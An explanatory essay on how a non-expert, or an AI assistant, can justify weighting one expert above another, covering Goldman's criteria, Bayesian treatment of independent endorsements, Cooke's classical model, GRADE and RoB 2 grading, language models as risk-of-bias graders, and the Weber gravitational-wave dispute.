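# Can AI systems justify weighting one expert's judgement above another's?

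## What justifies preferring one expert to another

Anyone who relies on experts will eventually meet two who disagree. A juror, patient or minister must then decide which to trust more without the expertise to settle the question themselves. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Socrates raises it in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. People now bring the problem to AI assistants, which are programs built on large language models that search the web and write an answer, often with a recommendation.

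Suppose cracks appear in the outside wall of a house. Reid, a structural engineer, inspects them and writes that the foundation is sinking and needs underpinning (extending down to firmer ground). Novak, another structural engineer, writes that the clay under the house shrinks in dry summers and swells in winter, and that the owner should measure the cracks for a year before spending anything. The owner gives both reports to an AI assistant and asks which engineer to follow, and the assistant recommends Reid.

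Along with that name, the owner might receive documents, such as a link to a guide on subsidence or Reid's entry in a professional register. These are artefacts, which a system provides without an argument for relying on them. The owner might also receive a summary of each engineer's view. Writing one takes some judgement about what matters in each report, but it doesn't favour either Reid or Novak. Reporters, too, often present experts' views without choosing between them. Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, cites the media scholar Matt Carlson's observation that a quotation shifts the burden of proof onto the source and spares the journalist from having to adjudicate.

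A ranking goes further and puts Reid above Novak. When a model composes one answer from several sources, called a synthesis, the ranking can be a matter of degree. Each source has a weight, which is how far its claim moves the final answer compared with the other sources' claims. The owner can't check a ranking given without reasons, and to act on it with any confidence needs a justified reason, which is a true consideration that bears on each engineer's likely accuracy about this wall and that somebody else could check. "Novak works for the insurer that would pay for the underpinning" could be such a reason. "Reid is a leading expert" doesn't qualify yet, because it leaves open who thinks so and on what grounds.

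### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, set the terms in which philosophers still discuss the problem. His novice has no opinions about the disputed subject, or too little confidence in them to use them as a test. The homeowner is in this position and so, unlike another engineer, cannot judge Reid by comparing Reid's claims with their own opinions. The philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have some reason not to. This does not help the homeowner choose, because it applies equally to Reid and Novak, who cannot both be right.

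The philosopher John Hardwig described a layperson's trust in experts as blind, because the layperson lacks the experts' own reasons. Goldman agrees that the layperson lacks those reasons but denies that this makes the trust blind. Even without Reid's reasons (which Goldman labels R), the owner may have other reasons (R*) for thinking that Reid's reasons are better than Novak's. Goldman compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime but can find out which witness was really there and which has poor eyesight. Goldman proposes that a layperson can similarly assess experts by their arguments, other experts' agreement with them, appraisals of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

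Much of what Reid and Novak argue will be esoteric in Goldman's sense, meaning that the owner cannot tell whether it is true or how strongly it supports the conclusion. The owner can still observe whether each expert answers the other. If Reid answers every point that Novak raises and Novak never answers Reid's, Goldman takes that as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that Reid knows more. He puts less trust in how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, because coaching can produce both. In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Grundmann doubts that debating performance deserves substantial weight, since a quack may debate as well as a competent expert. A novice who wants to count only the good rebuttals would need expertise to identify them.

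Appraisals come from people who have judged the experts themselves, such as universities and licensing bodies. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because certifiers pass candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the certifiers consider fundamental. The owner can infer from a licence that Reid once satisfied an examining board, but not much about Reid's view of this wall. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. Credentials also distinguish experts only coarsely, since Reid and Novak probably hold the same ones. Their colleagues may never have written down what they really think of either.

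Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That is a good reason to read a company's study with more suspicion, but it does not show that any given study is wrong. Some of the gap could arise because companies pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look promising. Comparing interests also doesn't help when both sides have something to gain, and Reid may own a firm that does underpinning. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole discipline, because every colleague the novice might consult would share it.

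Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who cannot judge an expert's present claims can still judge some past ones, because laypeople can later check some claims that only experts could assess at first. Today it takes an astronomer to say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell. A person who repeatedly gets such things right, when there are too many possible answers for lucky guessing, must have some method that others lack. Once a few experts have proved themselves this way, the novice can extend some trust to the people they train or vouch for. Formal schemes that weight experts by their scores on questions with known answers also treat past accuracy as evidence of expertise.

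Often, however, nobody has access to an expert's track record. Goldman concedes that a juror cannot collect the past results of rival witnesses, and Grundmann adds that history, mathematics and biology mostly do not yield predictions that a layperson could check. *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts* (Martire, Neal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "show-it" from "know-it" performances of expertise, which differ in how visible, measurable and immediate they are. The paper offers this distinction as a guide to when judging an expert takes more care.

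Even a visible record can mislead. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) points out that when a car mechanic fits new brake pads and they work well, this is evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, Reid's past clients can see that their houses still stand, but the houses might have stood without the underpinning.

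### What a second endorsement is worth

That leaves agreement by other experts. Suppose the owner finds a third engineer, Marsh, who agrees with Reid. How much should that count?

Suppose each engineer affirms a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and the owner starts at even odds that the foundation is sinking. (The figures are illustrative; Goldman proves the general case.) By Bayes' rule, the odds after a piece of evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For Reid's endorsement the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

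If Marsh inspects the wall without seeing Reid's report and reaches the same view, the ratio is 4 again, and the odds become 16:1, or about 94%. If Marsh signs whatever Reid writes, the signature would appear whether or not the foundation is sinking, so the ratio is 1. The owner then stays at 80%, however many more signatures of that sort are added.

The quantity that matters is

P(Marsh affirms | Reid affirms, claim true) ÷ P(Marsh affirms | Reid affirms, claim false)

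and Marsh's opinion adds something only if this is greater than 1. The copying need not be perfect to be worthless. Someone who goes along with Reid 40% of the time, regardless of whether Reid is right, is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, and adds exactly as little as someone who always does. A second opinion may, on the other hand, make use of the first and still be worth having. Say Marsh reads Reid's report, tries to pick holes in it, and ends up endorsing it 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The ratio is 1.5, the odds go from 4:1 to 6:1, and the owner moves to about 86%.

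Two reports are independent when neither is based on the other and they have no common source. A common source is easy to overlook. Reid and Marsh may never have met, yet both may have relied on the same faulty soil survey.

The same arithmetic applies to Novak's dissent. If he is as reliable as Reid, he rejects a true claim 20% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, so his rejection has a ratio of 1/4, which cancels Reid's 4 and returns the owner to even odds. The owner therefore needs some difference between them to justify preferring Reid. If Novak were right only 60% of the time, his rejection would have a ratio of 0.4/0.6, and the odds would be 8:3 for Reid's claim, or about 73%. Counting experts can mislead badly when some have copied others. Three independent engineers who affirm the claim outweigh ten who reject it if nine of the ten copied the tenth. The odds are then 64 ×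 1/4 = 16 to 1 for the claim, or 94% again.

John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat experts' opinions as independent unless there is evidence that they aren't. Goldman rejects this default because people in the same field very often take their views, directly or indirectly, from a third person or group. The default looks even weaker on the web, where one press release can appear on dozens of pages.

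A 2019 dispute over air pollution in Germany is a real example. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, had drawn up a statement that the legal limits on nitrogen oxide and particulates had no scientific justification. According to DW's *German lung doctors admit to mistakes in study* (2019), 112 of the 3,800 lung doctors asked to sign it did so. Euronews (2019) summarises its premise as being that a non-smoker takes in about as much nitrogen oxide in eighty years as a regular smoker does in several months, and smokers do not tend to die after several months. The German transport minister wrote to the European Commission asking for a review of the limits. The newspaper *Die Tageszeitung* then found errors in the calculations. Köhler admitted them and explained that he did practically everything himself.

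DW reports that Köhler had recruited the signatories himself. Some of them may have checked his figures, but the error was still there after 111 other people had signed, as one would expect if they were about as likely to sign a wrong calculation as a right one. As evidence for the calculation, the list added little to Köhler's own opinion.

### Whether using the criteria takes expertise

Grundmann uses the same dispute to argue that laypeople can choose well. In January 2019, before the errors came out, Köhler met the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a television talk show. Köhler was quick-witted and had common sense on his side, while Wichmann rather awkwardly cited numbers and one study after another. Both were professors. Grundmann thinks viewers should ignore the performance and the titles, and ask first who belongs to the scientific community that studies the matter, then what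 most of its members think. The order matters because viewers can't count how many experts agree until they know who the experts are. He argues that a look at Wikipedia would have been enough to answer both questions. Wichmann did research on the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides, Köhler directed a hospital and had never done such research, and the overwhelming majority of researchers shared Wichmann's view.

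The advice points in the right direction in this case, but it relies on knowledge that a viewer may not have. Köhler was also a former head of the German Society for Pneumology, which to most people would make him the person to ask about lungs. A viewer would already have to know something about how the science divides its work to see that the harm from low concentrations is a question for epidemiologists more than for hospital physicians.

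Levy accepts Goldman's criteria but argues that applying them in a serious dispute takes the very expertise that the novice lacks. His best example is independence. Every scientist depends on others. A biologist, for example, accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and ignores whole lines of research because colleagues have abandoned them. So the novice would have to distinguish healthy dependence from herding, and what is healthy may differ between glaciology and computational linguistics. Most lasting disputes also have credentialed experts on both sides. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of people who set out to cast doubt on established science. Each side can also accuse the other of bias, since climate scientists too depend on grants and care about prestige. Levy thinks the two sides are not equally compromised, but that a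 novice who honestly wonders whom to trust has no reliable way to find that out.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field passes judgement on a question in another, and they generally consider such judgements unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who adjudicates between experts does much the same thing, with less basis for judgement. Watson (2025) likewise argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to adjudicate expert disagreement.

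Levy himself gives much of the reply. He says that people do use the criteria and can gain knowledge that way, because the criteria let them extend trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts a university trusts the engineer who trained there, and someone who distrusts a company discounts the study it paid for. This helps people choose well if their existing trust is well placed, but it doesn't help those who trust the wrong institutions, even if they check credentials and funding just as conscientiously.

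How much Levy's objection matters depends on the kind of dispute. Levy remarks that when a criterion gives a clear answer, people have usually applied it already, so the disputes that last are those where it doesn't. Most of his examples are lasting disputes, such as those over climate change, vaccines and lockdowns, and in several of them well-funded people have worked hard to look like experts. In the dispute over the wall, nobody has spent money on making Novak look respectable, and the owner can call the insurer to ask whether he works there, which takes no knowledge of engineering. Levy also allows, in a footnote, that deciding between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one from scratch, because the person deciding can build on whatever the experts agree about. His objection seems to me too strong for the dispute over the wall, but about right for climate change.

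In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) offers another resource for public controversies. He argues that laypeople cannot tell a good reply to an objection from a bad one, but may rely on a conditional: if the objection were good, experts would have dealt with it by now, and news of any change in their opinion would have spread. The conditional works only for matters that people report on. One of Levy's exceptions is the date of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, and a private wall is an even clearer exception. The conditional also gives laypeople nothing to show a doubter. Levy admits that somebody who uses it to dismiss a bad objection to good science may be unable to tell his position from that of somebody who uses it to dismiss a good objection to bad science.

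### Sound reasons and faithful reasons

Goldman ends his paper by asking what intermediaries might help novices move from blind trust towards justified belief. An AI assistant is an obvious candidate, but the user would then have to judge the assistant too, by the same five kinds of evidence.

The assistant is built around a language model, a program that computes how probable each possible next fragment of text is, based on the text so far and a very large set of numbers fixed by training. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. With web search, the model first writes search queries. A search engine ranks and returns pages, and software copies passages from some of them into the text that the model continues. These steps may repeat several times before the model writes the answer, with links to some of the pages.

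A preference for Reid can enter at any stage. The search engine may find a page that praises Reid and miss one that praises Novak. The software may copy Reid's conclusion and cut off Novak's. The model's answer may depend on the order of the two reports, their length, or how often each expert's name appeared in its training text, as well as on things that bear on accuracy. The procedure does not automatically produce a separate record of how much each source counted.

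A model produces its stated reason by the same procedure as its recommendation. If it answers "Follow Reid, because Novak works for the insurer", the stated reason cannot have caused the recommendation, because the model wrote the recommendation first. The fact that Novak works for the insurer may still have influenced the choice, since it was in the input, but the sentence does not prove that it did. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A reason written at that stage can affect the answer, but whether it did remains an open question.

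The owner can check whether the reason is sound, meaning that it justifies preferring Reid, by confirming who employs Novak. This doesn't show whether the reason is also a faithful explanation, meaning that it matches what actually produced the answer. It would help more to give the assistant the same two reports with the employers exchanged, so that Reid works for the insurer. If the assistant still recommends Reid, and now cites his long experience, the insurer probably had little to do with the first answer, and the reason was sound without being faithful. A reason can also be faithful without being sound. "Reid's report is longer and sounds more certain" might accurately describe what led to the answer, but it would be a poor reason to dig up a foundation.

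A sound reason is useful even when it is not faithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the assistant reached its recommendation. If Novak works for the insurer, that counts against him equally whatever led the assistant to mention it. But if the assistant recommended Reid because Reid's report was longer, it would have done so whether or not the foundation is sinking. Its recommendation then adds no evidence, just as Marsh's signature added none when Marsh signed everything. The owner has one useful fact about Novak, but doesn't know what the assistant would have mentioned about Reid if Novak had written the longer report.

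## Weighting experts and studies by written rules

The homeowner could not tell whether the reason an assistant gave for preferring Reid had influenced its recommendation. A published rule that calculates the weight from the reason removes this difficulty, because anyone can repeat the calculation and check the result. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model is such a rule for experts. It quantifies Goldman's track-record criterion by testing experts on questions whose answers the tester knows and the experts don't. Medical reviewers use written rules to grade studies by how researchers conducted them.

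### How the classical model works

Suppose an analyst applies the model to Reid, Novak and Marsh. The owner wants to know how far the foundation will sink over the next year. A surveyor has measured how far ten other houses on similar clay moved last year, but the engineers have not seen the measurements. The analyst asks each engineer to estimate how far each of the ten houses moved.

For each house, an engineer gives three figures, called quantiles. The engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the 5% quantile, and the 50% and 95% quantiles work the same way. If Reid answers 2, 5 and 8 millimetres, he thinks there is a 90% chance that the house moved between 2 and 8 millimetres, and a 50% chance that it moved more than 5.

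The three figures divide the possible answers into four intervals. If Reid's probabilities are right, the true values should in the long run fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, which gives p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let s be the fractions that the analyst actually finds over N test questions. The gap between the two is

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

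where an empty interval contributes zero. It is zero if s and p match, and grows as they move apart. The calibration score is the probability that 2N·I(s, p) would come out at least as large as it did if the expert's probabilities were right. Statisticians call this a p-value, and the analyst reads it off a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (the four fractions must add up to 1, so only three can vary freely).

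Say that for Reid one true value falls in the lowest interval, four in each of the middle two and one in the highest. Then

I(s, p) = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.044

and 2N·I(s, p) is 20 × 0.044, or about 0.89. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 83% of the time, so Reid scores 0.83. Novak gets 4, 1, 1, 4. He was 90% sure of each of his ranges, and eight of the ten true values fell outside them.

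| True values in the four intervals | 2N·I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (Reid) | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 (Marsh) | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | 13.9 | 0.003 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 (Novak) | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

The third row would describe an engineer who always guesses low. Nine of the ten true values fall inside this engineer's 90% ranges, as they should, but the score is poor because all ten lie above the 50% quantiles.

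An expert can be well calibrated by being vague. If houses in the area move between 0 and 10 millimetres a year, spread roughly evenly across that range, an engineer who answers 0.5, 5 and 9.5 every time will score well without knowing anything about any particular house, so the model also scores informativeness. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's figures and the true value, and widens it by 10% at each end. The score for the question is the sum of p ln(p/r) over the expert's four intervals, where r is the fraction of the widened range that each interval covers. With a range of 0 to 10, the vague answer scores 0. Answering 2, 5 and 8 scores 0.23, and answering 4, 5 and 6 scores 1.15. The analyst averages these scores over the questions.

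An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness. Suppose Reid's informativeness averages 0.23, while Marsh and Novak give narrower ranges and average 1.15. The products are 0.19 for Reid, 0.12 for Marsh and 0.000006 for Novak. Anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. To set the cut-off, the analyst tries several values, scores each resulting combined forecast as if it were another expert answering the same questions, and keeps the value that scores best. If the cut-off is 0.05, Novak gets no weight, Reid gets 62% and Marsh gets 38%.

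Narrow ranges rarely make up for poor calibration in an expert like Novak, because calibration scores vary far more than informativeness scores do. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, looked at 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If Reid thinks there is a 10% chance that the owner's foundation will sink by more than 8 millimetres and Marsh thinks there is a 40% chance, the forecast is 0.62 × 10% + 0.38 × 40%, or about 21%. Averaging the experts' quantiles would be simpler, but *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) shows that this can produce a range where neither expert expects the answer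 to be. If one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the averaged range runs from 5 to 6.

The owner now has a justified reason for weighting Reid above Novak. Eight of the ten measurements fell inside Reid's ranges and two inside Novak's, and anyone with the surveyor's figures can confirm it. The reason is also faithful, since the weight comes directly from the calculation. People can still argue about whether those ten houses were a fair test for this one. The test also concerned movement in millimetres, whereas the owner has to decide whether to pay for underpinning.

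### Performance weights against equal weights

Weighting experts by performance requires good test questions, and giving every expert the same weight is much less work. Analysts had completed 45 studies with the classical model by 2006, and performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises two objections to this comparison. The winner was whichever combination had the higher product of calibration and informativeness, which is the model's own formula, and the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights. Performance weights also won in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 newer studies, but both objections apply to those studies too when they are scored this way.

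A better test would compare the forecasts with the quantity that the experts were hired to estimate, but that quantity rarely becomes known in time. So researchers hold back some of the test questions, calculate weights from the others and test the weighted forecast on the ones they held back. The decision analyst Robert Clemen pressed for such tests, and in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) he ran one on 14 studies, leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights won in nine, which could easily be luck. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) took 13 studies with at least 16 questions each, calculated weights from each half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke gives the probability of 20 or more wins by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more. The correct figure is about 0.005,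 which is still small.

Cooke also argued that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert says it lands heads 80% of the time, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts get equal weight, and their combined forecast for tails is 50%. If the tester holds back one of the tails, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast for the missing tail drops to 32%. Holding back a head has the reverse effect, so the weights always shift towards the expert who is worse at predicting the missing toss.

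Colson and Cooke instead calculated the weights from 80% of the questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies and found 42 wins, which would happen by chance about once in five million times. This answers the objection about reusing questions, but the winner is still whichever method has the higher product of calibration and informativeness. On the held-back questions, performance weights had a lower average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54) and won because their ranges were narrower. Someone deciding how high to build a flood wall might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

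The average also obscures cases where performance weighting failed. In a study Colson and Cooke label San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights however many questions were used to set them, and at the 80% split their score was less than half that of equal weights.

Forecasts can be judged by their distance from the true value, which the model's formula does not use. Colson and Cooke cite a test by Eggstaff and colleagues that covered 75 million predictions on held-back questions, and the middle of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth in 74% of them. Cooke and colleagues compared the sizes of the errors, apparently without holding questions back. Their baseline was the average of the experts' 50% quantiles, which is roughly what people get when they ask experts for their best guesses and average the answers. Its errors were typically 1.65 times as large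 as those of performance-weighted forecasts and 1.46 times as large as those of equally weighted forecasts built from the experts' full ranges. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, since equal weighting gave errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting did.

For example, on one question in their data, 48 experts estimated how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested by US officials were positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The experts' best guesses averaged 533 because a few very high guesses pulled the average up, while the middle of the combined forecast was close to 200 with either kind of weight. Cooke (2026) argues in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that experts make errors of this size often enough to make simple averages of their guesses unreliable.

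Calibration is also not quite the same as knowledge, as one of Cooke's own examples shows. Two forecasters give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. It rains on 5% of the days when the first says 5%, on 15% of the days when she says 15%, and so on up to 95%. It never rains when the second gives a chance below 50%, and it always rains when he gives one above 50%. Under a standard rule that scores each forecast separately, the second does better, by 0.835 to 0.665. Cooke treats this as a defect in the rule, because the second forecaster's probabilities are wildly inaccurate. But someone who knew both records and wanted to stay dry should listen to the second forecaster and take an umbrella whenever he gives a chance above 50%.

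### How much ten questions can show

Weighting experts by performance makes sense only if good scores reflect a lasting ability. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members. If experts' performance differed only by chance, shuffled panels should look like real ones. In the real panels, the best experts performed better, and the spread between experts was wider, than shuffling could plausibly produce. Cooke adds in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. If so, an assistant that prefers Reid because he is often cited is using a poor substitute for testing his performance.

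Some experts are better than others, but ten questions may not be enough to identify them. The psychologists Bolger and Rowe argue against unequal weights because, they say, nobody can measure expertise reliably enough. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites their estimate that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply to Bolger and Rowe, objects that they ignored the public data on how experts had performed.

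Both sides have a point, as the engineers' scores show. Reid and Marsh differ by two answers out of ten, one at each end, yet Reid's calibration score is eight times Marsh's. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so about one such expert in ten would do at least as badly as Marsh. The 62% and 38% are therefore partly noise. Novak's score of 0.000005 is too low to be noise, so ten questions are enough to justify leaving him out. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did best out of sample where the best expert was well calibrated. The public data concern whole panels, so they can show that the method usually helps, but not that it ranked Reid and Marsh correctly.

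The chi-square calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and they often aren't. If last summer was unusually dry, all ten houses may have moved further than a sensible engineer would have expected. An engineer who underestimated the movement for that one reason ends up in the third row of the table, with a score of 0.003. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the number of questions by a "design effect", which measures how much they overlap. With a design effect of 2, the ten houses count as five, 2N·I(s, p) falls from 13.9 to 6.9, and the score rises from 0.003 to about 0.07, which is above the cut-off.

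In Calleo's simulations, the uncorrected score failed up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold that should fail 5%. He also estimated that in each of three real social science studies, the 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

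Experts' opinions can also overlap, and the weights don't account for this. If Marsh copies all of Reid's answers, Marsh earns Reid's score, and Reid's opinion counts twice. Scores alone can't show whether two experts agree because they both relied on the same soil survey. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) proves in a mathematical model that a group reaches more accurate conclusions when its members explain their beliefs than when they only report them, because the explanations let others see which information is shared and count it once.

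*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) shows that the same formula works when the experts are language models. When all the models on the panel were good, a majority vote or a plain average did about as well as Cooke's weights. The weights had a clearer advantage when unreliable models joined the panel, because the test questions revealed which models were unreliable. They gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they did not come first on every measure.

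### Grading medical studies

A study of a drug has no track record, so medical reviewers judge it by its methods. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely used scheme for rating the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies normally starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are at risk of bias, have inconsistent or imprecise results, or concern different patients or outcomes from those in question. They also lower it if unfavourable studies have probably gone unpublished. They can raise the rating for observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large.

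Suppose five randomised trials suggest that a drug prevents strokes. Reviewers start by rating the evidence as high. In three of the trials, the doctors could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, so the reviewers lower the rating to moderate. The combined result is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm, so they lower it again, to low. They record both steps and the reasons for them, so a critic can accept the first and dispute only the second.

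Reviewers often judge the risk of bias in a single trial with a tool from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. The current version, RoB 2, covers five sources of bias: the randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, the measurement of the outcome, and the choice of which result to report. For each, the reviewer answers a few set questions, such as whether the staff enrolling patients could have known which treatment the next patient would get. An algorithm then uses the answers to propose a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. If the staff did know, it proposes high risk for randomisation, because they could have steered sicker patients away from the new drug.

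These grades are not weights in the way Reid's 62% is. When reviewers pool the results of trials, they usually weight each trial by its precision, in the simplest version by 1 divided by the square of its standard error. A trial with a standard error of 0.1 then counts four times as much as one with 0.2, even if it is badly biased. Reviewers use the risk-of-bias grades afterwards, to decide how far to trust the pooled result or to check whether it holds without the high-risk trials.

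People can disagree even when they apply the same written criteria. The questions in RoB 2 require judgement, for example about whether missing patients could have changed the result. For *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers independently applied RoB 2 to 46 trials that Cochrane reviewers had already graded, then resolved their disagreements. Their agreed judgements still differed significantly from Cochrane's. A model that disagrees with Cochrane may therefore be doing no worse than a competent person.

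### Language models as graders

*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* describes a test from February 2025. The researchers took one trial from each of 100 randomly chosen Cochrane reviews, and used 25 of the trials to develop their instructions to ChatGPT-4o and the other 75 to test it. The model graded each trial's risk of bias from the text of its methods, and the researchers compared its grade with the one that Cochrane's reviewers had agreed on. Agreement on the overall grade was higher than some published figures for agreement between human reviewers, but below the highest, which are around 80%.

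A model's accuracy in assessing risk of bias depends heavily on which tool it has to apply. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* cites earlier work in which models reached more than 85% accuracy with a modified version of Cochrane's original tool, which mostly requires finding explicit statements in the text. It contrasts this with Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that accuracy with RoB 2 fell to as low as 57% for some judgements. A model can easily find the sentence that says how the researchers randomised patients, but it has more difficulty deciding whether a departure from the planned treatment was serious enough to matter.

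Percentages like these somewhat overstate how well a grader does, because two graders will often agree by chance. Suppose a model and a human panel each rate trials at random, with 20% as low risk, 50% as some concerns and 30% as high risk. They will agree on 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3², or 38%, of the trials. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the model and the panel actually agree on 60% of trials, kappa is (0.60 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 0.35.

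The direction of the errors also matters. Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers* that their customised ChatGPT gave slightly more low-risk verdicts than the human reviewers did. A consistently lenient grader would lead readers to trust weak studies too much, even if it agreed with people most of the time.

Agreement on grades is also weak evidence that a model's reasons are sound. Suppose human reviewers rate a trial as high risk because a third of the patients dropped out, and a model gives the same rating because, it claims, the doctors knew who was getting the drug. The model counts as right even if the trial report states that the doctors did not know. The ChatGPT-4o study measured how often the model agreed with Cochrane and with itself on a second run, and the 46-trial study measured accuracy, kappa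 and time. None of these measures would catch the mistake. Someone would have to compare the model's written justification with the trial report, and that comparison matters more than the grade in judging whether the model's rating is justified.

These results are also old by the field's standards. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) was published in September 2026, but its test of RoB 2 on 29 trials was finished in February 2025. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests run in the spring of 2025 with ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3. Newer models may well do better. All of these tests also concern risk of bias, only one of GRADE's five grounds for lowering a rating.

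RoB 2 suggests a way to make a model's grades easier to check. The model could answer each of the tool's questions separately and quote the passage it relied on, and ordinary software could then apply the published algorithm. The step from answers to grade would be faithful in the same way as Cooke's weights, because the answers alone would determine the grade. It would still be unclear how the model arrived at each answer, but a reader could check whether the quoted passage supports it.

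Even so, the grade could only be as good as the trial report. If the report says that staff kept the allocations in sealed envelopes, both the model and a careful human reviewer will probably accept that claim. But a doctor who worked at that hospital may know that people used to hold the envelopes up to the light to read the allocations.

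## What experts know about one another that is not in print

The doctor who knows how people cheated with the envelopes could warn a reviewer, but only if the reviewer found her and asked. The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that scientists rely on this sort of knowledge all the time when they decide whose work to take seriously. He has spent most of his career among the physicists who look for gravitational waves, ripples in space-time that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls that he began in 1972 by visiting their laboratories to interview them. They were then arguing over whether Joseph Weber had already found gravitational waves.

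### Joseph Weber's unanswered papers

Weber hung two heavy aluminium bars, one in Maryland and one in Illinois, and looked for moments when both vibrated at once. Because each bar also vibrates at random, he looked for more coincidences than chance would produce. Around 1970 he reported gravitational waves at about a thousand times the expected rate. Six other experiments found none, and by 1975 nearly all physicists had concluded that he was wrong. But the journal never retracted his claim, and the news service Inside Science notes that it is still online.

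Weber kept publishing. His critics had accused him of adjusting the threshold for counting a vibration until he got the most coincidences, which can produce a signal from noise. In 1976 he replied in *Physical Review D*, a refereed journal, with data that showed an excess of coincidences at both high and low thresholds. Franklin (2010) found in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that nobody tried to answer this defence.

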